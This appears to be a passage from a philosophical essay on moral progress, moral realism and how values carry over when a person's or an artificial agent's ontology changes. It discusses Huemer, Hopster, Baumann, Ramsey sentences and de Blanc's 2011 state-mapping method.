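The abolition of slavery is a good test, since both sides claim to explain it. People had argued against slavery long before the nineteenth century, so a moral truth that was available all along doesn't explain why abolition came when it did. Hopster relies on Pleasants (2010), who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once the market economy offered wage labor as a competitive alternative. Huemer could reply that reformers can persuade people to change only a little at a time, and that wage labor reduced the change they had to ask for. But if wage labor explains the timing, the moral truth explains less, and a historian may reasonably leave it out.

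Huemer and Hopster also disagree about who brought about the changes. Huemer expects reformers to include an unusual number of writers, professors and leaders. Hopster says that if moral discovery were like mathematical discovery, we should find small groups of experts defending claims that were not obvious to others. He says we mostly find groups demanding what they were owed. He concludes that moral realism explains the history less well than antirealism, not that it is false. His "antirealism" includes the view that moral truths exist but depend on human minds, so he can still regard abolition as progress.

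People can also come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of a view. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) describes a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their individual reports of the movement differed widely at first, but converged when they had to describe it to a group. Hassan suggests that fear of standing out can produce moral agreement in the same way, and that a speaker's good looks or the prospect of lower taxes can produce it too. He concludes that a realist who appeals to convergence needs a detailed history showing that good arguments changed people's minds.

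Hassan goes too far when he adds that the mere possibility of other explanations is enough to defeat the realist's. Every explanation has possible rivals, even in physics, and we should ask which has the most evidence. Hassan quotes Shaun Nichols's complaint that there is too little historical evidence to choose among the many good accounts of how our moral norms began. But there is some evidence about the timing of abolition, and it favors Hopster.

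### Who counts

A structural realist needs some structure to carry over from old theories to new ones, and moralities can converge without that. If one empire conquered the world and replaced every local morality with its own, everyone would agree afterwards, but most of the old moralities might have contributed nothing to the agreement. Most of the changes on Huemer's list are reversals, in which people came to condemn what they had approved. An analogue of Fresnel's equations would be a relation that was in the old outlook and is still in the new one.

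Equal concern is the best candidate for a structure that moral theories keep as they change. In 1981 Peter Singer described a shift from impartiality within one's own group to impartiality among everyone. Hopster sets out the inference behind such a change in three steps: we should respect the interests of individuals in our tribe; there is no morally relevant difference between them and individuals outside it; so we should respect the interests of individuals outside the tribe too. On a structural reading, the relation of equal concern has stayed the same and only the set of people it covers has changed.

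Suppose fifty villagers have a hundred sacks of grain, and fifty strangers live over the hill. Under the old norm, each villager gets two sacks and the strangers get none. Under a new norm, each of the hundred people gets one. Everyone who counts gets an equal share under both norms, but the two arrangements are not isomorphic, because fifty people can't be matched one-to-one with a hundred. If we ignore the strangers, though, the villagers still stand in the same relation to one another as before. Newton's formula for momentum survives in a roughly similar way, as a good approximation in the special case of low speeds.

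The old norm also put villagers before strangers, a relation the new norm drops. A villager who cared about fairness can see the new norm as her old value applied more widely. Her neighbor, who cared that the village looked after its own, will think the others have abandoned his value. The two agreed about every sack of grain as long as nobody asked about strangers, so we can't tell from the old practice alone whether the new norm continues it.

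Sometimes a writer's stated reasons are evidence of what he valued. John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* argues for religious toleration but excludes atheists, because promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist". Huemer cites this to show how hard it was, even for a great reformer, to move far from the norms of his day. Locke's reason rests partly on a factual claim, that people who don't believe in God won't feel bound by their word. If that claim is false, his own argument gives no ground for excluding atheists, and tolerating them is continuous with his value. Someone who believed that only worshippers of God deserve toleration would not have changed his mind on learning that atheists keep their promises, so for him tolerating them would have been a new value.

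The moral circle widens mostly because people come to accept that there is no relevant difference between insiders and outsiders. Huemer thinks that people know such claims by intuition, while Hopster thinks that they reach them through consistency reasoning, the practice of treating like cases alike. For example, a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change one of her views. She could do so by no longer condemning dog fighting, and Hopster acknowledges that societies have often become less inclusive. Gods have also dropped out of the circle for many people, whose ancestors thought the gods' wishes mattered a great deal.

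The principle of treating like cases alike may have survived every change in moral outlook so far, probably because it excludes so little. An aristocrat can accept it and still insist that peasants are not like him. A person who kept only this principle through an ontology shift would lose almost everything she valued.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Some moral theories may differ from each other yet never disagree about what anyone should do. Baumann (2022) bases an argument against moral realism on this possibility in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*. He uses a distinction that Franz Dietrich and Christian List drew in 2017 between a theory's deontic content and its reasons structure. Its deontic content is the set of all its judgements that particular acts are right, wrong or permitted. Its reasons structure is its account of why those judgements hold.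 Two theories can have the same deontic content and different reasons structures.

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) describes two theories of this kind. On Parfit's version of Kant's ethics, people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will. Rule consequentialists believe people should follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argued that these are the same principles. If he was right, the two theories give the same verdict on, say, breaking a promise to a dying friend. But a Kantian thinks breaking the promise is wrong because not everyone could rationally will a principle that allows it, while a rule consequentialist thinks it is wrong because things would go worse if everyone accepted such a principle.

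Philosophers known as consequentializers construct such pairs deliberately. One theory might have a single rule, that one must never kill an innocent person. A consequentializer can match it with a theory that ranks every outcome in which I now kill an innocent person below every outcome in which I don't, ignores all other differences between outcomes, and requires me to bring about one of the best outcomes available. As long as I have some option other than killing, the two theories agree about which acts are permissible, even if killing one person would save five million. But killing is wrong in the first theory because it breaks a rule, and in the second because it leads to a worse outcome.

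Baumann's skeptical argument has three premises.

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give exactly the same deontic verdicts.
2. Some of those rivals are as believable as the originals.
3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should withhold belief from both.

On this argument, we should withhold belief even from our best moral theories. Baumann adapted it from a standard argument about scientific theories that fit all the same observations. He claims that if Parfit and the consequentializers are right, the argument is at least as strong in ethics as in science, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they are right.

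One might doubt the second premise, because theories with the same verdicts can differ in simplicity or in how plausible their reasons are. Consequentialists can argue that it is hard to see how doing what has the best outcome could be wrong. Their opponents answer that a consequentialized theory gives the wrong kind of reason, and it does seem odd to refuse to kill someone because of where the act comes in a ranking of outcomes. Baumann sees no agreed way to weigh these points. He adds that the skeptic has less to prove in ethics than in science. Scientists have many theories about different subjects, but a moral theory is supposed to cover all of morality, so the skeptic needs only one equally believable rival to the best theory.

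One objection to the third premise is that one of the two theories may be true even if nobody can ever find out which. The number of stars is either odd or even, whether or not anyone can count them. Baumann thinks this is much harder to believe about ethics. Stars can be too far away to count, but no such obstacle explains why people who deal with cruelty and broken promises every day could never learn what makes these things wrong.

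Another way to resist the argument is to deny that the theories are rivals. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics book, the new version would seem to contradict the original only because it used the words differently. W. V. Quine used this example to argue that theories with the same observable consequences need not conflict, and James Dreier makes a similar claim about consequentialized theories. In *Skeptical Repercussions*, a chapter of his 2025 book, Baumann replies that we have some idea of what a good outcome is before we adopt any moral theory, but no such prior idea of electrons, so moral theories that use the phrase "good outcome" can really disagree. Whether he is right depends on how moral words get their meaning.

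Baumann doesn't discuss a difficulty that the argument creates for the structural proposal. A structural realist who compares Fresnel's theory with Maxwell's finds shared equations that she can believe. Two moral theories with the same deontic content are sure to share only their verdicts. They differ in their reasons structure, which contains relations of the form "this is wrong because of that". Many of the relations that someone might want to carry through an ontology shift have this form, so a structural realist can't identify them by looking for what the theories share.

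### Trusting only the verdicts

Some may prefer to keep the verdicts and give up on the relations. Baumann develops a view of this kind, constructive deonticism, in *A New Position in Metaethics*, another chapter of the book. He models it on the constructive empiricism of Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science aims only at theories that are correct about what we can observe, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is correct in this way. On Baumann's view, ethics aims at theories that give the right verdicts, and accepting a moral theory involves believing only that its verdicts are right.

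A constructive deonticist chooses the most useful of the theories that give the right verdicts. For example, someone who wants to protect a human need that the law ignores may argue that people have a human right to have it met, because treaties and courts already use the idea of human rights. Baumann thinks this person can be agnostic about whether human rights exist, as long as she believes the need is worth protecting.

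Constructive deonticism rivals the structural proposal if we apply it to ontology shifts, though Baumann is writing about theories that compete at the same time. Imagine a woman who believes that lying is wrong because God forbids it, and who then loses her faith. Under the structural proposal, she would look for something that is related to lying as God's command was. A constructive deonticist would advise her to keep believing that lying is wrong and leave the explanation open. This is simpler, and it doesn't require her to match her old beliefs to her new ones.

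However, verdicts on old cases don't settle new ones. On the usual view, which Baumann follows, a moral theory covers all or nearly all of the cases that have a right answer, including those nobody has thought of, but nobody has a list of all these verdicts. If we had only Locke's list of the religious groups he wanted the state to tolerate, it wouldn't help us with a religion founded a century after his death. His reason does help, because we can ask whether members of the new religion keep their promises. Verdicts can also depend on an ontology as much as theories do. Someone who judges that it is wrong to defile a holy place can't apply this verdict if she comes to believe that no place is holy.

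Baumann says he is torn about whether to accept constructive deonticism, partly because he worries about the line between verdicts and explanations. Van Fraassen can say that we trust what we observe because of the senses we happen to have, but we have no sense organ that detects that an act is wrong without detecting why. According to Derek Baker (2021), we explain why lying is wrong by bringing it under a more general rule, such as the rule against treating people merely as means. If so, the explanation is a more general verdict, and it is hard to see why we should trust the original verdict but not the explanation. This would help the structural proposal, since some relations among verdicts would then be as trustworthy as the verdicts.

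He also worries that skepticism about theories may spread to their verdicts. Parfit hoped that we could be more confident in a verdict when several theories agree on it. Baumann objects that rival theories can't all be true, and that false theories give a verdict no support. That seems too strong. If three witnesses disagree about why a car crashed but agree that it was red, their agreement is some evidence that it was red. But this holds only if the witnesses didn't copy from one another, and moral theories fail a similar test. A consequentializer designs her theory to give the same verdicts as another theory, so their agreement is no further evidence for those verdicts.

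### What ethics has in place of prediction

The most serious difference between ethics and the case of light is that ethics lacks successful predictions. Baumann notes that if a moral theory's verdicts correspond to a scientific theory's predictions, nothing obvious corresponds to the observations that test them. He suggests that people's moral intuitions might serve as the observations, though philosophers disagree about how far to trust them. Alternatively, he says, underdetermination requires only that one set of claims fails to settle another, as verdicts fail to settle the reasons for them. This second answer is enough for a skeptical argument, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to imitate Worrall, whose argument starts from predictive success.

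The nearest thing to a novel prediction in ethics may be a principle with an unexpected implication that people later come to accept. Locke's argument for toleration, without his mistake about promises, implies that the state should tolerate atheists. Locke denied this, but most of his modern readers accept it. However, most of these readers grew up in societies that his principle helped to shape, while the bright spot in the shadow of Fresnel's disc would have appeared regardless of Poisson's upbringing. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for Locke's principle than the spot was for Fresnel's theory.

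J. L. Mackie saw a related difference, which Hassan develops. Scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about what kind of evidence would settle the matter. People who disagree about morality use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to sympathy, and they disagree about how much these prove. Huemer would reply that mathematical facts don't cause our beliefs about them either, yet we have mathematical knowledge. This may show that moral knowledge is possible. But mathematicians largely agree about what counts as a proof, so the comparison doesn't solve the problem that ethics lacks an agreed test.

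Without such a test, it is hard to rule out that moral relations survive because of what people are like. Nichols argues that norms that fit our emotions are more likely to last than norms that don't. Hassan mentions Nietzsche's story that the value of equality began as a way for the weak to protect themselves from the powerful and spread because most people feel safer with it. If either explanation is right, equal concern could survive one moral theory after another even if there were no moral facts. Fresnel's formulas are different because human wishes could not have made them agree with measurements.

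This is a serious problem for the structural proposal as a guide to truth, but much less of one for it as a rule of fidelity. If equal concern keeps its place in successive moral outlooks because of something lasting in human psychology, that is a reason to think people still care about it. The survival of an equation in physics gives no such reason. But the cause of survival still matters, because people may keep up a practice for advantages unrelated to its point. One of Hassan's examples is tenth-century Denmark, where Christianity was politically useful because the Germans threatened Danish independence. The spread of churchgoing there is therefore poor evidence of what the first converts valued.

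## Writing a value as a set of relations

To judge whether a new practice still serves an old value, we need a description of the value that doesn't depend on objects the new theory has dropped. A person's preferences seem to offer one, since we can record that she prefers one thing to another without saying what either thing is.

### Rankings and utilities

A medieval mother whose son has died might believe that his soul will go to heaven, to hell or to limbo, where there is neither suffering nor the sight of God. She would prefer heaven to limbo and limbo to hell. If we remove the names, a ranking of three outcomes remains.

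The ranking doesn't record how strong her preferences are. Suppose limbo is certain, but an angel offers to exchange it for a gamble between heaven and hell. Of two mothers with the same ranking, one might accept a one in ten chance of heaven, while the other might refuse nine in ten.

A utility function represents this difference. Let hell have a utility of 0, limbo 0.25 and heaven 1. A gamble is worth the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble that leads to heaven with probability p and otherwise to hell is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So she accepts the angel's offer if p is above 0.25 and refuses if it is below.

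Her choices don't completely determine her utilities. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number and then add a constant, the new numbers lead to exactly the same choices. Other changes may keep the ranking but alter the choices. The table compares the original utilities with two other sets, one made by multiplying each utility by 40 and adding 10, and the other by squaring it.

| | Original | Times 40, plus 10 | Squared |
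|---|---|---|---|
| Hell | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Limbo | 0.25 | 20 | 0.0625 |
| Heaven | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Chance of heaven that is exactly as good as limbo | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Step from limbo to heaven, divided by step from hell to limbo | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Utility of heaven, divided by utility of limbo | 4 | 2.5 | 16 |

The original numbers and the ones we get by multiplying and adding describe the same woman. On both scales, the step from limbo to heaven is three times as big as the step from hell to limbo. The ratio of the utilities themselves changes with the scale, so we can't conclude that she thinks heaven is four times as good as limbo. In the same way, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, since those temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Nor does the utility of 0 mean that she is indifferent to hell. The squared numbers describe a different woman, who would accept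 a one in ten chance of heaven.

Neither the ranking nor the utilities show why she thinks heaven is best. She may want her son to be with God, or to be free of pain, or to be waiting for her when she dies. Any of these could produce the same numbers, much as two moral theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. A man choosing among three jobs could have the same utilities, and his preferences would then have the same structure as hers.

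### When the outcomes disappear

Suppose the mother comes to believe that there is no afterlife. Her ranking of heaven, limbo and hell then no longer applies to any outcome she thinks possible.

She can use the old utilities only if she first matches the new outcomes with the old ones. Let U be her old utility function and let f be a rule that pairs each state s of the new ontology with a state f(s) of the old. Her new utility function is then:

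U′(s) = U(f(s))

Her old preferences supply U but not f. Suppose she now thinks that people will either remember her son with love, forget him, or remember him with contempt. There are six ways to pair these outcomes with heaven, limbo, and hell, and her old ranking fits all six equally well. It seems natural to pair love with heaven, being forgotten with limbo, and contempt with hell. But two of the six pair contempt with heaven, and under either of them she would hope that people despise her son.

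The new outcomes have no order until the mother pairs them with the old ones, whereas the wives in Russell's example of married couples already had an order, and only one pairing matched it to their husbands' order. If she already has preferences among the new outcomes, she can check a pairing against them. But then she is relying on those preferences, and the ranking of heaven, limbo and hell adds little.

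Comparisons with ordinary things partly solve this problem. Perhaps she would once have sold a field to pay for prayers that she thought would raise her son's chance of heaven from 50 to 60 per cent. She still knows what a field is, so this comparison preserves some information about how much her son's fate mattered to her. It doesn't tell her what she should now be willing to sell the field for.

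Pairing contempt with heaven is absurd because she thought of heaven as a place where people are loved, and the utilities leave this out. To carry her value over, we would need to write down how heaven was connected with love, pain and the other things she cared about.

### Ramsey sentences

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, proposed a way to state a theory's relations without using its special terms. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains it with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe. The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, but they understand them from what the detective says each person did.

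The detective could have begun instead with "There are three people such that..." and told the same story about them. This version is the Ramsey sentence of his theory. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

We can do the same with a small moral theory whose moral terms are "harm", "owed" and "right". We start by listing three commonplaces that contain them.

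1. Breaking someone's arm on purpose is a harm.
2. Making up for a harm is owed, and whatever is owed is right.
3. People who believe that an act is right tend to do it.

The next step is to replace each moral term with its own variable wherever the term appears. X replaces "harm", Y replaces "owed" and Z replaces "right".

1. Breaking someone's arm on purpose has X.
2. Making up for something that has X has Y, and whatever has Y has Z.
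3. People who believe that an act has Z tend to do it.

These are no longer claims, because X, Y and Z don't stand for anything yet. To make them into a claim, put "there are properties X, Y and Z such that" in front of all three together. If T(harm, owed, right) stands for the original theory, the Ramsey sentence is:

∃X ∃Y ∃Z T(X, Y, Z)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The sentence implies that some properties are related to one another, and to broken arms and people's beliefs, in the way that harm, being owed and rightness are according to the commonplaces. We can also use it to define each moral term. For example, an act is right if and only if there are properties X, Y and Z such that T(X, Y, Z) holds and the act has Z. This definition isn't circular, because the condition after "if and only if" contains no moral terms.

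According to Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, our real moral terms get their meanings in this way from folk morality, the whole body of ordinary beliefs about right and wrong. This view is called moral functionalism. Folk morality has three sorts of clause, and the toy theory has one of each. Input clauses, like the one about breaking an arm, go from a non-moral description to a moral judgement. Internal role clauses connect moral terms with one another. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with what people do.

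A Ramsey sentence keeps connections that a utility function loses. In the toy theory, making amends is right because it is owed, and owed because of the harm. A utility function would show only that the person prefers outcomes in which people make amends. But the toy theory doesn't specify whether breaking an arm is worse than breaking a promise, or by how much. Someone who cares about such differences would need numbers as well as commonplaces.

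The Ramsey sentence also keeps ordinary words, such as "arm", "people" and "believe". Lewis calls these O-terms, meaning the terms we understood before the theory. They keep their old meanings while variables replace the moral terms. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, points out that if we replaced every such word with a variable, the sentence could no longer pick out anything in particular.

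So a Ramsey sentence works better than a ranking when only the moral part of an ontology changes. Someone who stops believing that wrongness is disobedience to God can still look for properties that are connected in the right way with broken arms and amends. But if "people" and "believe" disappear too, as Dai feared they might in an ontology of particles, the sentence has the same problem as the mother's ranking. We could replace those words with variables as well, but each replacement leaves fewer words with fixed meanings to identify the moral properties by.

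Even without such a drastic change, it may be unclear which words to replace with variables. van Roojen (1995), reviewing an earlier paper by Jackson and Pettit, asks whether "rational" and "reason" are moral terms. If we treat them as variables, he suggests, it may be easier to find other ways to fill all the roles. If we keep them as ordinary words, it is doubtful that we have defined morality in terms of purely natural properties.

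### Choosing the commonplaces

For words about the mind, Lewis proposes collecting platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. This is harder in ethics, where people disagree about so much. Jackson and Pettit find their clauses partly by looking at how people argue for and against moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leads to the most happiness, say that it permits punishing innocent people, that it wrongly requires us to do what is best however great the sacrifice, and that nobody could live up to it. Jackson and Pettit classify these as objections to the theory's implications for input, internal role and output clauses, in that order. They think that if utilitarians could answer all three, there would be nothing left to argue about. Moral functionalism explains why, since on this view the clauses that these objections rely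 on give moral terms their meanings.

This argument shows that such clauses matter to us, but it isn't clear that they matter as definitions. *Against analytic moral functionalism* (2000) objects that the input clauses are substantive moral claims. Hermann Göring, for example, rejected the claim that all human beings have equal moral standing, and he wasn't confused about what the words meant. The objection is less serious for someone who only wants to write down her own value, because she needs commonplaces that she accepts, whether or not others could deny them without misusing words.

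She does have to worry about a problem with truisms that Robinson (2008) raises in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*. People pick up sayings from religion and popular philosophy that have little influence on how they apply the words in practice. The mother might say that all she wants is for God's will to be done, although she has only ever prayed for her son to be spared pain. One could instead look at how people use the words in particular cases, real or imaginary. But Robinson warns that the same sayings may affect people's answers about imaginary cases, and that different people may answer differently.

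Folk morality also contains mistakes and contradictions. For example, many people believe both that we should always save the greater number and that we should never kill one person to save five. Nothing can fit both beliefs, so they would have to revise at least one. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson therefore proposes that we use mature folk morality, which is what folk morality would become after enough debate and critical reflection. Jackson and Pettit hope that this process will lead to agreement, but they accept that we might end up with several consistent moralities that resemble one another.

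Robinson also points out that people might all come to agree because of propaganda, and nobody would want to define "right" by the result. So we have to say what kind of reflection counts and show that people today are committed to reflecting that way. Otherwise it is hard to see why the outcome should determine what they mean now.

Using mature folk morality in the structural proposal means correcting a value before translating it. This makes sense if we want to know which moral relations are real, since a mistaken belief is a poor guide to them. But a person who asks only whether she still has her old value may not want it corrected first. The mother could find that, after enough reflection, she would have stopped caring about heaven even if it had existed. That would be a reason to let the value go, but it wouldn't help her carry it into her new ontology.

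### How much detail to keep

Suppose the mother, while she still believes in heaven, tries to describe it by its relations to other things. If she says only that it is a state after death in which her son feels no pain, her description will still fit something after she stops believing in an afterlife, namely being dead. She would then have to conclude that everyone who has ever died is in heaven. If she adds that her son will be reunited with the people he loves, that he will be close to God, and that this will last forever, nothing in her new ontology will fit the description.

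Lewis noticed the same trade-off in scientific theories, writing in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of things but more likely to fit none. He thought scientists could reasonably hope that exactly one set would fit a good theory, at least if the O-terms keep their meanings. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, doubts that we can assume this about ethics. If folk morality is weak enough that something is sure to fit it, it may be so weak that several things do.

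The toy theory is too weak. Let X be the property of causing pain, Y the property of making up for pain, and Z the property of winning the neighbors' approval. In a village where people always approve of making up for pain, all three commonplaces are true, because people tend to do what they think their neighbors will approve of. But if the neighbors also approve of persecuting a harmless old woman, then persecuting her is right by our definition. We could rule out this case by adding the commonplace that it is never right to persecute the innocent.

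We can't keep adding commonplaces indefinitely, though. If we add that an act is right whenever it leads to the most happiness, and persecuting an innocent person ever has that result, nothing will fit the theory. Robinson notes that a philosopher who attributes an inconsistent theory to ordinary people must conclude that their moral words refer to nothing. Removing the inconsistency will often be more sensible.

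Papineau thinks that it usually doesn't matter which assumptions we include in a definition. His example is "atom", which we might define by three assumptions: that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that different kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. If we left out the one about ratios, "atom" would presumably still refer to the same things. Papineau recommends making a definition more precise only where its imprecision leaves it unsettled what the word refers to.

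An ontology shift is likely to produce such cases. The builders of the diamond machine could have described carbon by the bonds it forms, or by both its bonds and its atomic weight, about twelve times that of hydrogen. While they believed all carbon atoms were alike, the choice would have seemed unimportant. Once the machine learns about the heavier carbon-14, the choice determines whether a crystal made of it counts as a diamond.

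One way to avoid choosing in advance is to keep the rich description and accept whatever comes closest to fitting it. Lewis imagines that the detective got one detail wrong, and Y went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. Strictly, the story is then true of nobody, but we would still say that Y is Peacock. Lewis's rule is that the terms refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it is near enough and nothing else comes equally near. Jackson and Pettit make a similar allowance for moral terms. They point out that when physicists split the atom, it was sensible to drop the requirement that atoms be unsplittable and go on believing in atoms.

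Lewis admits that "nearest" is hard to analyze, and it is harder still for values. We don't mind the detective's mistake about the time because we want to know who killed Mr. Body. But we can't work out which part of the new ontology the mother should care about just by counting how many of her commonplaces are still true. Being dead fits the commonplace about pain. Being remembered by a loving family arguably also fits the one about reunion, but only if being remembered by people is a way of being with them. If she cared most that her son was close to God, neither is near enough, however many of the other commonplaces are true. She could give some guidance by writing down, before she loses her faith, which commonplaces she would give up first.

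## Finding the match between the old theory and the new

The grieving mother had utilities for heaven, limbo and hell but no rule for matching the new outcomes to the old ones. In 2011 de Blanc proposed a way to compute such a rule. It uses only how the states lead to one another and what the agent would sense in each, ignoring the states' names and anyone's feelings about them. In his example, which is small enough to check by hand, the method gives a sensible answer for the goal he chose and a stranger one for another goal.

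### States, actions and sensations

De Blanc assumes that both ontologies are finite state models. Such a model has a fixed number of states, and the agent can't directly see which one the world is in. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to another state or stays in the same one, and the agent senses something. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the probability of each sensation depends only on the resulting state.

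His agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

We can write the old model as three tables of probabilities. R₀ has a column for each square the agent might be on and a row for each square it might reach by moving right. L₀ does the same for moving left. A₀ has a column for each square and a row for each of the three sensations. R₁, L₁ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the five-square model. The actions and sensations are the same in both models because they belong to the agent's body, not its theory. They are anchors, terms whose meaning stays fixed through the change.

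De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. It plays the part of the mother's missing rule f, except that for each new state s it gives a probability to each old state t. The new utility is an average, as it is for a gamble:

U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t, s) U(t)

He writes this as U ∘ φ, which means "apply φ, then U". If φ matches the fifth new square to the fourth old one with certainty, the fifth square inherits the fourth's utility. If φ treats a new square as half one old square and half another, the new square gets the average of their utilities. These probabilities express how well each old square can stand in for the new one, not the agent's uncertainty about where it is standing.

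φ must meet three requirements. It must not depend on how the states are labeled, it must be an isomorphism if the two models are isomorphic, and it must nearly be an isomorphism if they are nearly isomorphic. Only the third is useful in practice, because an agent would have no reason to switch to a new model that was isomorphic to its old one. De Blanc expects the third to apply because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other.

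### Two models that simulate each other

To measure how close a map comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc borrows an idea from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if, whatever either one does at each step, the other can do something matching and end up in a matching state. The two corridors aren't bisimilar, because an agent that starts at the left end and keeps moving right will see the right end after three moves in the old model and four in the new. So he looks for the maps that bring the models as close to bisimulation as possible.

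He needs a second map, from old states to new, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not exactly reverse φ. Suppose the agent wants to use the old model to predict what will happen if it moves right from a square in the new model. It uses φ to translate the square into the old model, looks up the move in R₀, and uses φ⁻¹ to translate the result back. This calculation is the product φ⁻¹R₀φ, read from right to left, and it should be close to R₁. In the other direction, φR₁φ⁻¹ should be close to R₀. The sensations should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

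"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities, q, approximates another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

It is zero when p and q are the same. If one outcome is certain according to p, the formula reduces to log(1/q), where q is now the probability that the approximation gives to that outcome. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.11 if q is 0.9 and about 1.02 if q is 0.36, and it is infinite if q is 0. For two tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this sum as small as possible:

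D(R₁ ‖ φ⁻¹R₀φ) + D(L₁ ‖ φ⁻¹L₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(R₀ ‖ φR₁φ⁻¹) + D(L₀ ‖ φL₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in his paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the two terms for sensations. Those products are undefined because the tables' row and column counts don't match, so the version above follows his verbal description.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc searched for the best maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random numbers, makes small changes, keeps the ones that improve the score, and stops when no small change helps. Such a program can stop at a local optimum, a solution better than all its near neighbors but worse than some solution further away. His program found several, and he reports the best result of ten runs. The table shows φ, with each column giving the old squares that stand in for one new square.

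| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the old corridor match the ends of the new one, the squares next to the ends match each other, and the new middle square corresponds to about half of each old middle square. The agent's old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so its new ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and it should stand at the right end. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible answer. He allows, as a stretch, that the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

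He also observes that translating a state and then translating it back loses little. An agent that begins on the second old square returns to it with probability 0.851. His printed table wrongly gives a probability of 0.137 that the third old square comes back as the first. Multiplying his two maps gives 0.001, and 0.137 would make the probabilities in its column add up to more than 1.

Translating in the other direction, from the new model to the old and back, loses more than de Blanc suggests. If we start at the new middle square, the probability of returning to it is only 0.276, which is lower than the probability of arriving at either of its neighbors. Predictions from that square also get worse. In the new model, moving right from square 3 always leads to square 4. Through the old model, the probability of reaching square 4 is only 0.36, which adds about 1.02 to the sum that de Blanc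 is trying to minimize. No choice of φ can give the old theory a middle square.

### A goal in the middle

The right end is an easy goal to translate. Exactly one square in each model produces the sensation "right end", so the sensations alone determine the match. The middle squares all look the same to the agent, and only the pattern of moves distinguishes them. If the actions and sensations had no fixed meaning, the corridor could equally well be matched in reverse.

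Suppose the goal had been to stand on the second old square, a case that de Blanc doesn't discuss. The old utilities are (0, 1, 0, 0), and the same map turns them into (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The agent used to value only one square, but now it also values the next one about half as much.

This changes how the agent behaves. It has no action for standing still, so it has to keep moving unless it is at an end. Under the old goal, the best it could do was visit square 2 on every other step, and it made no difference whether it spent the steps between on square 1 or square 3. Now, if its utility adds up over time, it gets 1 for every two steps by alternating between squares 1 and 2, and 1.503 by alternating between squares 2 and 3, so it will always choose square 3 over square 1. The translation has created a preference between those squares that the agent's builders never expressed.

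The 0.503 isn't arbitrary, though. In the old corridor, the second square was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the first description fits square 2 and the second fits square 3. A builder who cared about being near the left wall should want (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), while one who cared about the distance to the exit on the right should want (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Under the old model, the builder had no reason to specify which, and the map divides the new middle square evenly because it doesn't contain that information either.

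A graded goal is better than a definite one, which would depend on where the search happened to stop. If we matched each new square to the old square with the highest probability, the new middle square would count as the second old square, by 0.503 to 0.496, and the utilities would be (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). But the corridor is symmetrical, so a map with those two numbers exchanged, and everything else mirrored to match, would score exactly as well, and under that map the middle square would have utility 0. Asking the builder, if she is available, whether she cared about the wall or the exit would be better than either approach.

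### What the procedure needs

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says he means it as a start on the subject. The method applies only to finite state models with the same actions and sensations, so it doesn't help an agent that gets a new camera along with its new theory. He also leaves open what to do about continuous models and about models whose time steps have different lengths. These restrictions would exclude most real changes of theory. When physicists replaced particles with fields, for example, neither theory had a finite number of states.

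The method also becomes impractical for large models. Each state describes the whole world, so the number of states multiplies with every new thing the model includes. A world of 300 light switches, each on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could write down φ as a table, so it would need a shorter description, such as one that matches switches with switches. Most of the work is finding that description.

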